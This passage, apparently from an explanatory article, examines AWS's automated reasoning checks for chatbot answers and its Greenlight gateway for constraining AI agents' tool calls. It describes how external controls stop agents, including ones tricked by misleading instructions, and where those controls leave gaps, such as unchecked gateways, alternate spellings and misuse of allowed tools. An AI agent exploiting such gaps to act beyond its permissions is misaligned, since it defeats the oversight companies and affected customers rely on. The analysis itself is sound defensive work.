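The repeated translation also takes 5 to 15 seconds on average. According to AWS, the service works only in US English and needs the complete answer before it can start, so a chatbot cannot display a checked answer word by word. An and colleagues add that numerical tables, cross-references and unstated assumptions are hard to translate without vetting, and that vetting a large document is a significant expense.

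### Errors the solver cannot see

A proof is reliable only if the translation it starts from is accurate. Translation also seems to be the main reason for the low recall. Even with one translation per answer, when no disagreement between translations could block approval, the service approved only 28% of the correct answers. The rest probably failed because the policy model lacked a rule or variable, or because the translation lost part of the answer.

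Those failures at least lead to caution, but a wrong translation can also produce the expected verdict. Suppose a policy grants leave after 12 months of employment, and a chatbot tells someone with 20 months that they qualify. If the service translates 20 months as 24, the verdict is still Valid. The error does no harm this time, so nobody notices it. A similar error would matter for someone with 10 months of employment if the service translated 10 as 14.

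Singh, Ganguly and colleagues at Case Western Reserve University and AWS studied errors of this kind in *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026). They had reference translations for 197 problems, and counted a language model's translation as faithful only if it and the reference each followed from the other. Of the 950 translations they tested, 260 produced the expected verdict but differed in meaning from the reference.

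The researchers then compared ways to detect the unfaithful ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The solver's verdict alone must score 0.5 because it is the same for faithful and unfaithful ones. A vote among five samples scored 0.863. A language model they had trained on solver-labeled examples scored 0.961, and 0.955 once they removed problems whose wording also appeared in its training data.

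The 260 cases don't provide an error rate for the AWS service, which compares the meanings of its translations as well as producing a verdict. But the vote's result suggests that agreement is a useful but incomplete sign of a faithful translation. A trained verifier might catch some of the errors that agreement misses.

Law is harder to translate into logic than the usual test material. In *NEUROSTAR*, Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026) used four language-model translators to turn Virginia's driving laws into a logic that can express the order of events. All four translations had the same meaning for 25.0% of the laws, compared with 86.7% of the items in an established benchmark. The laws averaged 273 words, while the benchmark items averaged nine. This result applies mostly to how the AWS service builds a policy model. An and colleagues describe no comparison of rival translations at that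 stage and rely on people to find the mistakes.

Saha and colleagues compare formulas using a program that looks for a sequence of events that one formula allows and another forbids. A language model checks that sequence against the text of the law, and the translators revise their formulas. For 89 of the 106 laws that the researchers reviewed, the final formulas met a condition that every correct formula must meet, though they may still be wrong in other ways.

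Cook ranks autoformalization first among the field's challenges, and he told The Cognitive Revolution that getting the specification right is "by far" the hardest part. His example is a rule that all data "at rest" must be encrypted. Engineers first have to agree on what counts as encryption, then decide whether data are at rest if they circulate endlessly through a network and never reach a disk.

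The check also depends on the company's own rules being right. Cook told Software Engineering Daily that it is fairly common for a written policy to turn out wrong once a chatbot starts to apply it. He counts this as a benefit, because customer complaints lead the company to the faulty rule. By then, though, the checker may already have used that rule to approve wrong answers.

### Outside opinions and customers' results

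Nobody outside AWS appears to have published a test of the service. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) gives its recall as 15.6%, but that figure comes from AWS's researchers. Outsiders could not repeat the main test exactly, because AWS has not released its altered version of ConditionalQA.

The experts ITPro interviewed were reacting to the December 2024 preview, before AWS had published these measurements. Van der Putten thought the checks could be very useful in narrow domains with known rules, but warned against treating them as a "silver bullet". Leonid Feinberg, who heads the rival vendor Verax AI, said other products already worked this way with limited impact, and that language models were too unpredictable for such simple tools. The low rate of wrong approvals is some evidence against Feinberg's view, while the low recall and the work of vetting fit van der Putten's fairly well.

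Cook told VentureBeat that some customers had let AWS review documents and answers that people had marked right or wrong. He said the tool performed about as well as humans with the rule book in front of them, but he gave no figures. He also recalled colleagues with a background in logic arguing over an answer for several messages before realizing that the tool had been right.

The results from named customers measure time and effort. Amazon's own logistics business cut an engineering review from eight hours to minutes, according to AWS News (2026). First Education & Technology Group reduced the work of setting up rules by as much as 80%. The carmaker Lucid Motors cut financial forecasting from weeks to less than a minute, but in AWS's *How Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock transform generative AI compliance*, its head of business finance attributes the saving to forecasting tools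 built by the consulting firm PwC. The checks were added to those tools to test the forecasts against financial rules.

PitCrew, another customer, uses the service to review drafts of Form ADV, which investment advisers file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. AWS emphasizes that compliance teams get an explanation with every result. The explanations could make reviewers faster and more consistent, but someone would have to count the errors they later find in approved forms to know how reliable the check is.

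## Can the same method make AI agents trustworthy?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools, for example by sending a payment, rebooking a flight or running a program it has just written. Its mistakes can take effect at once, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer does harm only if someone relies on it. Cook told Software Engineering Daily that agent safety is probably the subject that interests him most.

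Cook's argument starts with how organizations control people. He uses the term "socio-technical mechanism" for any procedure that relies on people to make or check decisions at certain points. The police are one example. He avoids certain acts because his employer could call them and he doesn't want to go to jail. Agents are taking over work that such mechanisms used to govern, and they don't fear jail. A company could hold an engineer responsible for everything their agents produce, but Cook doubts this would work on a large scale. Someone with a thousand agents writing code would spend all their time reading it and still miss things.

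Cook wants people to write down in advance what must stay true when an agent acts. A leadership team would agree on what it means by confidentiality, for example, and a language model would help turn the definition into logic. An automated reasoner would then check each command or program that an agent proposes before it runs. Companies could copy good definitions from one another and show them to auditors.

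AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, argued for such checks in December 2026 by estimating that an agent with a 0.1% error rate has about a 35% chance of getting through 1,000 steps (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*). The exact figure is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that a single one ruins the task, so agents that notice and repair their mistakes will do better.

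### Rules about the order of events

An action that is harmless in itself can be wrong because of what came before it, so specifications for agents often have to describe sequences of actions. In All Things Distributed, Cook gives the example of two procedures, p and q, whose calls must strictly alternate. If p is a manager's approval and q is a payment, the agent can't make two payments on one approval.

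Temporal logic expresses such rules by adding operators for time to ordinary logic. Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, explains three of them. "Always P" means that P is true now and in every future state, "next P" that it is true in the next state, and "eventually P" that it is true now or in at least one future state. Alternation also needs "until". Here, "¬p until q" means that no p happens before the next q, even if q never comes. The rule is then

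always (p ⇒ next (¬p until q)) and always (q ⇒ next (¬q until p))

| Sequence of calls | Allowed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| p, q, p, q | Yes | The calls alternate |
| p, p, q | No | The second p comes before any q |
| p, q, q | No | The second q comes before another p |
| q, p, q | Yes | The rule doesn't say which call comes first |
| p | Yes | The rule doesn't say that q must ever follow |

The last two rows show how easily a specification can leave something out. A company that wrote only this rule would let the first payment go out without approval. To prevent that, it would have to add "¬q until p", starting from the first step.

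It might also want every approved payment to go out, which is written "always (p ⇒ eventually q)". A checkpoint between the agent and its tools can't enforce this rule. The checkpoint can refuse a second payment, but it can't make the agent send the first one, and a delay never proves the rule broken because the agent might still pay later. Cook wants to cover both rules that forbid bad outcomes and rules that require good ones to happen eventually. The second kind is close to his early work on whether programs finish, which he began after noticing how often a Windows developer in his carpool said "eventually". But proving that a program will finish requires analyzing its code, and nobody can analyze a large language model in the same way.

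In Cook's banking example, a bank wants to be sure that its agents never pass information between its consumer and investment arms. Checking each agent separately isn't enough. If a consumer agent may write to a shared folder and an investment agent may read from it, customer data can cross over while both agents stay within their permissions. Cook would define an "envelope" for each agent, use software to keep the agent inside it, and then reason about what the agents could do together.

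AWS's security team already does something similar for whole services. It analyzes their code and infrastructure to find where data can flow, and uses the results to maintain rules such as "credentials are never logged". The same technique could show that no route connects the bank's two arms. If the bank needs a route, perhaps because both arms report to one compliance office, someone still has to judge whether a particular message gives away too much, which is much harder to express in logic.

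### How Greenlight checks an agent

On December 1, 2026, AWS released a preview of Greenlight, a service that sets limits on agents. In its Chinese press release, issued under the name 亚马逊云科技, AWS promises that agents will always stay within set boundaries.

*AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the process. At first the agent can't reach any tool or network destination, and the customer's team decides which ones to open. A language model drafts rules from material such as the company's procedures, security standards and records of earlier tool calls. Automated reasoning then flags rules that conflict and finds ways the agent could reach resources it isn't approved to use. Before the team accepts a change, it can see which recorded calls the change would have blocked. A gateway or sandbox then checks every tool call against the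 approved rules. Because these checks happen outside the software that runs the agent, the agent can't alter the rules.

The proof therefore concerns the rules, and nobody has to predict what the language model will try. AWS made the same point about an earlier version of the gateway, saying that the approach scales only if policies are easier to reason about than the agent's behavior. The gateway can also still stop an agent that has been tricked by a misleading instruction into attempting something forbidden, as Shashi Bellamkonda of the research firm Infotech points out in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026).

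Greenlight also avoids a weakness of the chatbot checks, which have to translate every answer into logic. A tool call is already a structured request with a name, fields and values. Frank Dickson, chief analyst at Dickson Research, told CBINEWS that logic handles such requests very well. Over a thousand steps, even a small chance of mistranslation at each one would add up. The company's policy still needs translating into rules. People can inspect that translation before the agent starts work, but an error in the rules affects every call they cover.

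Dickson says that enforcing rules outside the agent is not new, since AWS's earlier gateway policies and a Microsoft toolkit released in April 2026 both do it. Greenlight adds an analysis of the rules before they take effect. A solver checks whether any possible order of the agent's tool calls would break a rule. The rules can depend on what has already happened during a task, as Cook's alternation example requires. The solver also looks for permissions that are harmless separately but dangerous together, such as access to customer records and the ability to send outside email.

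According to Wheatley (2026) in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, AWS claims that a policy shown to hold in one scenario can be trusted in any. This is a poor description of a proof, which covers every scenario that the model of the system can represent. Success in one scenario is little evidence that the policy will hold in others.

### No passenger left stranded

Shawn Bice, AWS's vice president of AI services, gives the example of an airline that handles 100,000 rebookings a day. A 1% error rate could strand 1,000 travelers. Faye (2026) reports in *AWS executives* that Greenlight suggested a rule against stranding any passenger, then produced a proof of it.

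Taken literally, Bice's rule can't be proved from rules about an agent. If a storm grounds most flights and the rest are full, some passengers will be stranded whatever the agent does. The proof must either assume that there are enough seats or define "stranded" more narrowly. One provable rule would be that the agent never cancels a booking until the passenger has a confirmed seat on another flight. The gateway could enforce that by refusing the cancellation. But if the airline had canceled the flight, a passenger could wait at the airport for two days without the agent breaking the rule. Most people would understand Bice's rule to mean that every passenger eventually gets a seat, and a gateway can't guarantee that by blocking calls.

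The proof also depends on the airline's other software. Dickson says that, according to AWS's documentation, Greenlight's analysis assumes that tools correctly report what they did. If the booking system confirms a seat that it has already sold to somebody else, the agent can follow every rule and the passenger still can't fly. A rule written for one spelling of a value also doesn't cover other spellings, so a rule for flights marked "canceled" might miss those marked "cancelled". The permission check covers only the gateway that the customer specifies, so it doesn't rule out the agent reaching a different one.

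Blocking a mistake also leaves the passenger without a new booking. If the agent made a mistake in 1% of cases and the gateway caught every one, 1,000 passengers a day would still need another attempt or help from staff. That is much better than stranding them, but the gateway doesn't make the agent any more capable.

Delta Air Lines plans to use Greenlight to verify that its agents follow the airline's policies. LoanLogics, which sells mortgage audit technology, wants to check its agents against thousands of policies from government agencies, investors and banks. Dickson cautions that such commitments aren't the same as results in production.

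### What Project C2 found

AWS is also using the combination on the software that agents depend on. In the announcement *Project C2*, AWS vice president Brooker and scientist Soonho Kong report that language models and automated reasoning together found over 800 bugs in 22 popular open-source projects (Brooker, 2026). Some were race conditions, in which the result depends on which of two processes acts first. These bugs are hard to find by testing because events can happen in so many orders. When three machines use a protocol called Paxos to agree on a value, the events in a single round can happen in over 90,000 orders, even if no messages are lost or repeated.

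The 800 bugs are good evidence that combining language models with formal logic works on real software, but weaker evidence that the models need formal logic to find such bugs. The announcement's title describes them as bugs that "the most advanced models miss". Brooker bases that comparison on AWS's experience, and AWS does not appear to have published a test in which a language model searched the same projects alone.

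Other developers have had success with a much simpler setup. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalize a software kit in Lean and sometimes in TLA+, a specification language. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs and race conditions. This result supports Cook's general case for combining language models with formal logic, but gives less reason to think the work requires a specialized product.

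Bug-finding also tolerates specification errors better than the guarantees AWS offers for agents. Tolmach and Klaus say that a run like Cherny's finds bugs very effectively but doesn't yet establish whether the code is correct, because a proof covers only its own model and specification. If a wrong specification produces a false alarm, a developer can try to reproduce the reported bug and then dismiss it, but no alarm alerts anyone to a rule missing from an agent's specification.

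### Disagreement, computing power and assumptions

Cook's concern that people disagree about rules is more pressing for agents, because somebody has to settle the disagreement before the agent acts. One of his examples of contradictory law is copyright, where some laws define a protected work as the author's original intellectual creation but also protect works that require no creative human input.

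Companies have the same problem. Bellamkonda expects security, legal, communications and finance departments to want a say in an agent's rules. Finance can set a limit on refunds, but a person has to interpret an instruction to use good judgment with upset customers. Dickson adds that most companies keep their policies in binders, in the heads of a few long-serving employees, or in exceptions that nobody recorded. Developers can use Greenlight without knowing automated reasoning, but they need to understand the business. Millward (2026) reports in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* that Garman told AWS's consulting partners that customers "need your help" to put such tools into practice.

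Computing power also limits the method. Proof search is NP-complete at best, as Cook concedes, and the number of possible action sequences grows quickly with each step an agent takes. An agent with ten tools can make 20 calls in 10²⁰ different sequences. A solver can check many of them at once, but it can still run out of time.

How hard it is to check an agent's action depends on the action. AWS's existing tools for access policies and networks deal with decidable problems, which an algorithm can always answer, and Cook calls their solvers "unbelievably fast". Checking one tool call against fixed rules is usually this kind of problem. If an agent writes a program with loops, checking it before it runs is much harder. The proof may need an invariant, a statement that stays true each time a loop repeats, and Cook says language models are now fairly good at suggesting them. Even so, Dickson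 notes that some of Greenlight's checks reach no conclusion. When that happens with an agent's action, the checker has to either block an action that may be harmless or allow one that may be harmful.

Somebody also has to choose what to leave unproved. Engineers who verify a program don't usually also prove that the compiler and the microprocessor work correctly. Cook says this choice takes taste and that few people can make it well. With agents, the assumptions extend to booking systems, identity checks and everything else the agent relies on. Dickson advises customers to treat every result of the form "verified, provided that …" as a list of conditions they still have to check.

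### Can anyone write down every harm?

Sean Falconer, who interviewed Cook for Software Engineering Daily, asked whether people would have to foresee every situation in which an agent might get into trouble. Other specialists have raised related doubts, including Mike Dodds in an essay for Galois titled *Specifications Don't Exist*. Wayne, who teaches TLA+ and advocates its use, points out that people need a property before they can verify it, and calls it "nonsense" that formal methods will solve the problem of agent-written software once and for all.

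Cook accepted that people still have to decide what to allow. Amazon gives its employees written leadership principles to guide them when they can't ask the boss, but agents lack human judgment and need more concrete rules, such as a ban on sending money to certain countries. As with the scenarios that test a policy model, a reasoner can pick out revealing cases for a committee or family to review. If they later dislike what an agent does, they can change the formula and replay the agent's past actions to see what the new version would have blocked.

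This is a sensible way to find mistakes in the rules, but the cases can differ only in the formula's variables. With the approval rule, a reviewer would probably soon see the sequence that starts with an unapproved payment. But if the formula had no variable for the recipient, no reviewer would see that a payment went to a fraudster. Replaying old actions can show which calls a new rule would have stopped, but not what the agent would have tried instead.

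Blocking everything by default makes the task easier, because a company can list what an agent may do instead of every possible harm. If the company forgets a tool that the agent needs, the result is usually a delay. But an agent can also misuse an allowed tool, for instance by emailing customers false information. Bellamkonda would like AWS to explain whether the system allows an action that no rule covers, blocks it or asks a person.

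Revising a rule after a failure works best when the damage can be undone. Dickson suggests first running new rules in a mode that only records what they would have blocked, and naming a person responsible for each rule. Until people trust the rules, Dickson would keep a human involved in any action that can't be undone. For those actions, at least, companies would still need the human reviewers whose workload Cook hopes to reduce.
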